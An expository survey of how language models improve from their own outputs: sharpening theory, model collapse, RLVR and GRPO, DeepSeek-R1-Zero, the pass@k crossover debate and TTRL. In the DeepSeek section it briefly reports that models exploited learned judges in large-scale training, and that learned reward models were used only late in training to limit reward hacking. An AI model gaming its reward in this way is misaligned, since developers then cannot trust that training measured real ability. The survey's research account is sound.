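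*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan, 2026) starts from a plateau in gains. A judge trained on known answers can learn that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. The paper's method gives the model a correct solution to compare against, which often lets it find a flaw it would otherwise miss. One copy of the model sees this reference solution and writes a critique, and another copy learns to produce the same critique without seeing the reference. The second copy also earns a reward when its verdict is right. Once trained, it works without reference solutions.

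One experiment tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, or in none. A judge criticized each solution and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On the problems the model had sometimes solved, final accuracy was 27.4% with a trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems in a science benchmark, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained judge and 2.1% with the untrained one.

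To test the plateau, Wu and Raghunathan first trained the model with RLVR until it stopped improving. They then continued training it in the revision loop, with critiques from the trained judge and a reward for a correct final answer. First-attempt accuracy without the judge rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR produced no improvement.

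The trained judge accounts for only part of the improvement. In a further run, the model criticized its own solutions without special training as a judge or any reference solutions. Averaged over both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained judge supplied the critiques. Practice at revising therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gain seen with the trained judge. The trained judge made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without.

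Even the run without reference solutions used known answers to reward the model's final attempts. Wu and Raghunathan tested only one iteration of this training, on one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a second iteration would add as much or whether gains would level off again.

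## What a model can gain from its own output alone

Without an answer key, a self-training loop has only the model's samples and the model's judgments of them. Training on these can move probability onto the answers that the model already rated highest, which Audrey Huang and colleagues named sharpening.

### Sharpening on one question

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A majority vote over enough samples picks A. Training on the samples that agree with the vote makes A more probable, and repeated rounds push its probability towards 1. Accuracy on this question therefore rises from 50% to nearly 100% if A is right, but falls from 30% to nearly zero if B is right.

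Sharpening a model until it always gives its most common answer can raise average accuracy even if it makes the model worse on most questions. Suppose that on every question in a test, the base model gives one answer, A, 50% of the time and another, B, 30% of the time. A is right on 45% of the questions and B on the rest. The base model scores 39%, and the sharpened model, which always answers A, scores 45%. But the sharpened model always gets the other 55% of the questions wrong, while ten tries by the base model would have included the right answer 97% of the time.

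The general definition covers any self-reward, meaning a score that comes from the base model with no outside feedback. Votes, self-assigned grades and the model's own probabilities all qualify. A sharpened model is one that answers question x with, approximately, the answer y that maximizes the self-reward:

π_sharp(x) ≈ argmax_y r(y | x)

Audrey Huang and colleagues proved their theorems for the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole answer, r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x). A model can need training to produce its own most probable answer because it generates answers one token at a time. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.3. After Y, one ending has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding,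 which always takes the most probable next token, starts with X and misses the most probable answer.

Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method works for every model. Training can make the most probable answer easier to find by raising its probability. Any probability above one half is enough, because greedy decoding then always finds the answer.

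### Two ways to sharpen, and how many samples they need

Audrey Huang and colleagues analysed two families of algorithm. SFT-Sharpening (for supervised fine-tuning) samples N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes on it. RLHF-Sharpening uses reinforcement learning to raise the self-reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. With log-probability as the reward, its ideal result is

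π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, this squares the three probabilities in the example and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At β = 0.25, it raises them to the fifth power, which gives A a probability of 0.92 after rescaling, but the order of the answers never changes.

How much sampling this takes depends on coverage, which is how often the base model already produces its own top answer, y*. The coverage coefficient is

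C = average over questions of 1 / π_base(y* | x)

For the example question, 1/0.5 is 2, so it takes two samples on average to see A once. When solutions are long, even the most probable one can have a probability of only 0.001, which makes the question's term 1,000. A few such questions dominate the average. If nine questions in ten have a term of 2 and the tenth has 1,000, C is about 102.

SFT-Sharpening needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², where ε is the share of questions on which it may fail. Halving that share therefore takes about four times as many samples. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per question can do much better. Drawing more samples for the questions that need them reduces the total to C/ε.

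Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on C if it explores unusual answers and the model has a simple enough mathematical structure. For one class of very simple models, the improvement is exponential. The method also requires the most probable answer to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed ratio. But exploration only finds the base model's most probable answer sooner, because the reward is still the base model's own probabilities.

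None of these theorems says that the favourite answer is correct. That has to be established by experiment.

### Does the model's favourite tend to be right?

The experiments tested seven general-purpose models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and an eighth on a number puzzle. Each model wrote 50 answers per question, and the one with the highest log-probability was kept. This method beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, but not on every task.

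Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination tested, so the self-reward carries some information about correctness. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples, and more samples sometimes made the results worse. One cause was a weak base model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The other was that a short answer usually has a higher total probability than a long one, so selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K for this second reason. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the answer, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

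SFT-Sharpening then trained two of the models on their own most probable answers. The gains are relative to the untrained model's accuracy with greedy decoding.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2 ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6 |

These figures are probably near the upper end of what the method achieves, because Audrey Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had already looked promising without training and reported the best point in each training run. Mistral 7B got much worse at first, then spent about 90% of its training recovering. Still, the experiment confirms that training can give a single answer at least part of the benefit of drawing 50 samples.

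### Where the 2022 result exceeds sharpening

Before the theory of sharpening existed, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), an early paper on majority voting, suggested fine-tuning a model on the voted answers to make a single run more accurate. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues did this with PaLM later that year. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose to 73.5%, just below the 74.4% that the base model had reached by voting, as the theory predicts.

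The sharpening explanation also predicts that voting accuracy will stay the same, because sharpening makes the most frequent answer to each question more frequent but never replaces it. But voting accuracy rose to 82.1%, so the most frequent answer must have changed from wrong to right on some test questions.

PaLM was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, so what it learned had to carry over between questions. For example, suppose a model usually applies a tip to the whole restaurant bill, as it should, but on one awkwardly worded question it does so in only 40% of samples and leaves out the appetizer in 45%. Training on the easier questions strengthens the correct habit, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, the correct answer could become the most common one on the awkward question too. The model would then have corrected its most common answer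 using only its own output, by applying knowledge it already had from other questions.

The higher temperature used for the trained PaLM's vote may explain a little of the rise, but it doesn't explain why the trained model's single answers beat the base model's vote on three of the six benchmarks. Better formatting might have contributed to that result, as it did for two of the models in *Mind the Gap*. Even so, PaLM seems to have gained more than it would from sharpening its answers to each question separately.

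### The information argument and its reply

A more basic objection holds that a closed loop receives no new facts about the world, however it rearranges what it has. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let M be some fact about the world, W_0 the base model, Q the set of training questions and W_t the model after t rounds. If the loop uses nothing else except random numbers, then

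I(M; W_t) ≤ I(M; W_0, Q)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If neither the base model nor the questions contain any information about the year a bridge opened, no amount of sampling, voting and retraining can recover that year.

Plain imitation doesn't even reorganize what the model has. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor R trained to reproduce the output of a model P. Its average loss is

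H(P) + D(P ‖ R)

When a successor model R is trained on unfiltered samples from an old model P, its expected loss is H(P) + D(P ‖ R). H(P), the entropy of the old model's output, is fixed. D(P ‖ R) measures how far the successor's distribution is from the old one, and is zero when the two are the same. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy of the old model, and any improvement has to come from the rule that selects which outputs to train on.

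The reply is that a model may contain knowledge it can't readily use, and computation can make that knowledge usable. The digits of a large number determine its factors, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of work. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical of self-improving language models, accept this point and give an example with exact numbers. Suppose a prize is in one of n boxes and there is time to open b of them. The information this gives about the prize's location is, on average,

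log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, so that full knowledge of its location is 3 bits. A searcher gains 0 bits by opening no boxes, 2 on average by opening four, and all 3 by opening seven. Opening the boxes gives the searcher access to their contents without changing them.

Both sides of the argument are correct, and how much each matters depends on the subject. In mathematics, the answer follows from definitions and rules that a model has probably seen, so the difficulty of searching for the answer limits the model long before missing information does. For facts about the world, missing information can limit the model immediately. This fits the finding in *Mind the Gap* that models could filter their own answers to mathematics problems with some success but gained almost nothing on factual questions.

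A training loop can remain open even when a model writes all of its training data. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won, regardless of how the program rates its moves. Zenil and colleagues therefore classify a loop as open or closed by what judges the model's output. They also point out that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need a judge that stays reliable while the system changes every other part of itself, and perhaps the judge too.

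### A closed loop in simulation

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and externally checked loops in a small simulation with 48 binary sequences, each generated by a simple rule such as a repeating pattern. A program started with eight bits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received more bits over 14 cycles. Each new bit was the chosen rule's prediction in the closed loop, and the true value at a randomly chosen position in the externally checked loop.

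The closed loop ended with an accuracy of 0.538 on a 64-bit continuation of the sequence, about where it had started and little better than guessing. It found the correct rule for only one of the 48 sequences. When given true bits instead, the program reached an accuracy of 0.990 and found 42 of the 48 rules. A third version, which requested the bit it was least certain about, found all 48. In all three versions, the chosen rule fitted every bit the program had accepted, so that fit could not show which versions were learning.

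The result illustrates the information argument well but is weak evidence about language models. The bits a rule predicts always fit that rule, so the closed loop had almost no way to improve. The program also began with only eight bits of evidence, whereas a pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge and can check an answer by a different method from the one that produced it. The external check was also unusually informative, because with only two possible symbols, learning that a prediction is wrong reveals the right one. A model that is told its proof is wrong still has to find a correct proof.

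Another experiment in the same paper supports the reply. The researchers fixed the evidence at 16 bits and let the program search increasingly long rules. With the longest rules allowed, four ways of weighting the candidates reached accuracies between 0.643 and 0.748, compared with 0.544 for a small neural network trained on the same bits. More computation therefore improved accuracy with the same evidence, though the program had the advantage that its list of 11,250 candidate rules included the right one.

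Closer evidence comes from an actual language model. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and looked at 22 competition problems that the base model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on solutions from a stronger model improved performance on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training improved it on zero to two. One of the three used an answer key to select correct solutions, but the model rarely wrote any to select. A stronger model can supply them. The comparison was inconclusive for the ten problems that the base model had never solved.

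### Model collapse

Research on model collapse suggests that closed loops can destroy knowledge, not just fail to add it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In the preprint's experiments, each generation of a model trained on samples from the generation before, and the total number of samples stayed the same. The models first lost rare kinds of output and then became steadily worse.

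Chance is enough to start the process. Take answers A, B and C again, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but with no vote. Draw ten samples and let their frequencies become the new probabilities. There is an 11% chance that C doesn't appear at all, and if it doesn't, it can never return. A standard measure of variety is V = 1 − Σp², the probability that two random answers differ. With N samples per generation, its expected value shrinks by the same factor every time:

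E[V_next] = (1 − 1/N) · V

V starts at 0.62 and, with ten samples per generation, falls to an expected value of about 0.22 after ten generations. Eventually only one answer is left. It has a 50% chance of being A, the same as A's original probability, so expected accuracy never changes. A majority vote also ends with a single answer, but it consistently favours the one that was most common at the start.

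In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces what came before, since new text on the internet mostly adds to the old. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, error on held-out stories rose, and by the eighth generation one model was producing words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's to them, error stayed level or fell.

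They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. After n generations, the test error is

- with replacement: E₁ · n
- with accumulation: E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65 · E₁

where E₁ is the error of the first model. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by about 1.63. Generation i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

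Keeping the original data matters as well as the amount of data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow but kept only model-written stories in it, the language models still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation was also less successful with a model that generated images of faces. Its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the regression formula, no later model is better than the first, so accumulation prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model.

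Outside data can also keep reducing a self-training loop's error as its share of the total shrinks, if the share shrinks slowly enough. In a simple mathematical model by Zenil and colleagues, each generation mixes the true distribution with the previous model's. If the true distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only a tenth of the original error remains after nine generations. If the share shrinks much faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains permanently.

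### Why filtered self-training is different

Most of these collapse experiments train each new model from scratch on unselected output, whereas the self-training methods of 2022 to 2025 start from a pretrained model and select what it learns from. STaR and ReST-EM also restart from the original model in every round, so damage to the weights can't build up. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtered data to future work. Neither their results nor the earlier collapse results show whether filtered self-training is safe or must fail.

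With filtering, the model shifts toward the outputs the judge accepts instead of drifting at random. Filtering by an answer key or by majority vote reduces variety, but if B is correct in the example, only the answer key keeps it.

Filtered training can still damage a model. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on 1,163 problems that it could solve only some of the time. After self-training, the model failed 88 to 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with about 8 when they retested a model without self-training. They chose these problems to make small changes visible, so the rate of loss on ordinary problems is probably much lower.

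## Checked answers and the limit set by the base model, 2025

In January 2025, two groups reported much larger gains from training models on their own checked answers than earlier loops had achieved. ReST-EM had added about 6 points on the MATH benchmark over three rounds. One of the new systems added 31 points on MATH, and the other added 62 points on a harder competition. Like STaR and ReST-EM, both used external verifiers, so checking alone can't explain the difference. The new systems also started from stronger base models and searched much more extensively for answers.

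### rStar-Math

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained two small models together. One writes solutions. The other, a process reward model, scores individual steps. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. The first model proposes several possible next steps for a problem, each with an explanation in words and a piece of Python code that does the calculation.
2. A computer runs the code to check the step.
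3. A method called Monte Carlo tree search extends the steps into full solutions, returning more often to those that have led to good results.
4. Both models train on the solutions the search has found, and the next round starts with the improved models.

Running the code catches arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show whether the code solves the right equation. The process ran for four rounds on 747,000 problems and produced millions of solutions, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

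Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the system solved an average of 8 of 15 problems. The trained model searched with the help of the step scorer to get these scores, so they reflect both training and test-time search. That makes the 31-point gain hard to compare with ReST-EM's, where the model answered once. *rStar-Math* presents the result as achieved without distillation from stronger models.

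### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a simpler loop on a far larger model. The Chinese company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the right places. A simple rule compared mathematical answers with the known ones, and test cases checked code.

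This was RLVR on a large scale. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A_i, the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than average. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of them are correct, the mean reward (ignoring the format reward) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

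Training then maximizes

J = E[ (1/G) Σ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

- G is the number of answers in the group.
- ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Raising ρ_i for a good answer, or lowering it for a bad one, increases J.
- The clip limits how much one batch can change the model. With ε = 0.2, a good answer brings no further benefit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.
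- D measures how far the model π has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without fixing a limit on it.

STaR only copies correct answers, whereas GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely.

DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Its later model, DeepSeek-R1, used learned judges of helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

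The revised version of the paper reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. A majority vote over multiple answers raised it to 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain depended on letting the model write more.

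The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in DeepSeek-R1 with example conversations and several more stages of training. The added training barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, so nearly all of the mathematical gain had come from training on checked answers. But it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares chatbot responses, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

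### The "aha moment"

Partway through training, DeepSeek-AI's model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then rechecked its steps. DeepSeek-AI connected this to a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training and called it clear evidence of self-evolution. In its account, researchers provide the right incentives and the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Readers understandably took this as a model teaching itself to reason.

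The account is right that nobody gave the model fine-tuning examples of rechecking, but the pretraining data probably contained plenty of rechecking. According to DeepSeek's appendix, that data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek concludes that the base model could already generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This is close to the sharpening account of self-training.

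Other base models also recheck their work. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints a solution by Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model gets a negative number, notes that this is impossible, tries again, reaches a contradiction, then changes its approach and gets the correct answer, 73. The researchers picked this solution from 2,048 attempts at the hardest questions. Reinforcement learning can make such occasional behaviour routine, which is a large practical change even if the behaviour is not new.

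### When the base model overtakes

Training can raise a model's score on the first attempt while leaving it able to solve fewer problems, even with many attempts. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
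|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and solves almost every problem within 256.

Yue and colleagues looked for this crossover in April 2025. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME. They also tested two coding models and one that answers questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models typically overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

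The sets of solved problems also overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed but failed on four that the base model solved.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing on 821 others. The scores are percentages.

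| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

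The paper's claim that base models consistently do better at large k is too strong for these experiments. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms. On the new problems, models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256, and on a 500-problem sample of MATH, models trained with any of the six did. The differences are small and don't show that training added much, but training does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

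GRPO may fail to learn from hard problems because it samples only a few answers to each. Yue and colleagues sampled eight per problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is only a 15% chance that any of the eight will be correct. If none is, the problem contributes nothing, while training on other problems keeps changing the weights. With 32 samples, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 48%. This increase did improve pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k grew. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap either, so lower variety is only part of the explanation.

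The researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own most typical output, which suggests that the base model could have generated those solutions. This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it supports the broader results but adds little to them.

Unlike the models trained with RLVR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns, while RLVR selects from those the model already has. Xu and colleagues' results on rarely solved problems are consistent with this conclusion.

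### Lucky guesses and useful answers

Large values of k make guessing a serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model with varied answers has more chances to hit the right number than one that repeats the same mistake, so guessing is likely to favour the base model.

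Yue and colleagues took GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and checked by hand for at least one valid rationale behind the correct answers. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME, they removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, they found valid rationales for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six.

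These numbers are small, and the checks may have been too lenient. The printed solution to the residents problem, presented as correct, adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905, which cancels the first error. The method is sound, so the answer wasn't a guess, but the reasoning as written doesn't support it. The coding results show the same crossover and are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

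A separate objection is that someone who asks a question once is better off with the trained model in the example. The base model's 256 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one, and even then they take 256 times as much computation as a single answer. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to measure the limits of a model's ability and say that it does not measure practical use.

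### ProRL and the invisible leash

In May 2025, *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argued that training for long enough, with measures to keep the model exploring, can take it beyond its base model. In their view, the crossover appears mainly in areas where the base model was already well trained. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and periodically reset the reference model during training.

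Two months later, in *The Invisible Leash*, Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models with far more attempts per problem. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. The team counted the problems that each trained model had gained or lost the ability to solve, compared with the model it started from. Most comparisons allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts, and some up to 16,384.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
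|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance would produce some gains and losses even in an unchanged model, but in about equal numbers, so it could explain Phi-4's figures but not ProRL's.

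The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance because ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 problems and missed 841, leaving about three times as many to lose as to gain. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the missed ones, so the rates are much closer than the counts.

The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles that involve counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30% and the base model 40%. ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested on three other tasks, including a different version of graph colouring, and these results are the study's best evidence for expansion.

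Whether an ability counts as "new" here depends on the number of attempts. As Fang Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle it can already write any solution. If a correct solution goes from one in a billion attempts to one in ten, it makes little sense to say that the model could do it all along. But a trained model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts may also still be able to solve it if given more.

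They also acknowledge that even rare false passes can distort results at these sample sizes. The risk is clearest on AIME 2024, where the base model reached 93.3% and ProRL 83.3% with 8,192 attempts, a difference of three problems. That many random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer to any AIME question. Guessing may be more likely to help the base model, because ProRL's final answers were much less varied, although its word-by-word choices had become slightly more varied.

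Longer training didn't reliably help. Fang Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, it solved more problems than its base model for a while, then fewer. The training recipe differed from ProRL's, so the result doesn't refute the claim that the right measures can sustain exploration.

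A further comparison used two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one fine-tuned on worked solutions from a mathematics dataset and the other trained by DAPO on the same dataset's problems. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored 40.8% with one attempt per problem, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version scored higher, at 66.9% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks. Like distillation, it trained the model on solutions the model had not written itself.

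### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

The same training can also produce very different gains in two models that start at about the same level. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

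Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama, especially verification and backtracking. This training can strengthen only behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

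To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if their reasoning showed the same behaviours. Empty rationales, or placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%. The benefit therefore came from the pattern of reasoning rather than from correct answers or extra length.

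This is strong evidence for one game and two small models. Llama's limit under reinforcement learning was real, but a modest amount of outside text raised it. The text came from a stronger model, so the first step was a kind of distillation, although Llama needed a way of working rather than the answers. In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on web mathematics selected for the same behaviours, and Llama again matched Qwen's improvement.

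### The dispute in 2026

Evidence for the crossover continued to appear in 2026. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Strozzi that found the crossover on problems in a specialized programming language, where answers are easy to check. They still list ProRL's argument for prolonged training as the opposing view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) has a title that answers the question Yue and colleagues asked, in nearly the same words. A curriculum controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. In principle, this could help with GRPO's blind spot, since a model that has first learned from easier problems may occasionally answer a hard one correctly.

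The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides find large gains in single-attempt accuracy. Fang Wu and colleagues accept that some tasks show real expansion within the number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change it.

The main gap in the evidence is scale. The longest run in the table from Yue and colleagues was 450 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps from a base model nearly a hundred times larger. Neither Yue's group nor Fang Wu's included DeepSeek-R1-Zero in its comparisons, so their results cannot show how much of that model's 62-point gain on AIME was already within reach of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

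## Rewards from majority vote and confidence, 2025

RLVR needs a known answer or a set of tests for every training problem. In spring 2025, several groups kept the reinforcement learning but took the reward from the model itself, using either a majority vote over its answers or its confidence in them. Early results came close to training with an answer key. Many of them came from Alibaba's Qwen family of models, and later work gave reasons to distrust gains on that family.

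### TTRL and the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Sample 64 answers from the current model and find the most frequent one.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't.
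3. Update the model on 32 of the answers with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

TTRL takes a new majority vote over the updated model's answers on every pass, whereas the 2022 experiment took a single vote over the original model's answers. TTRL also trains the model to make losing answers less likely instead of discarding them.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or from about 4 of the 30 problems to about 12. It also rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

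This procedure does not show the model any answers, so it is a fair way to do well on a fixed batch of questions, but it gives a poor estimate of how the model will do on new ones. For that reason, Xu and colleagues used separate training questions in their 2026 audit. However, Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

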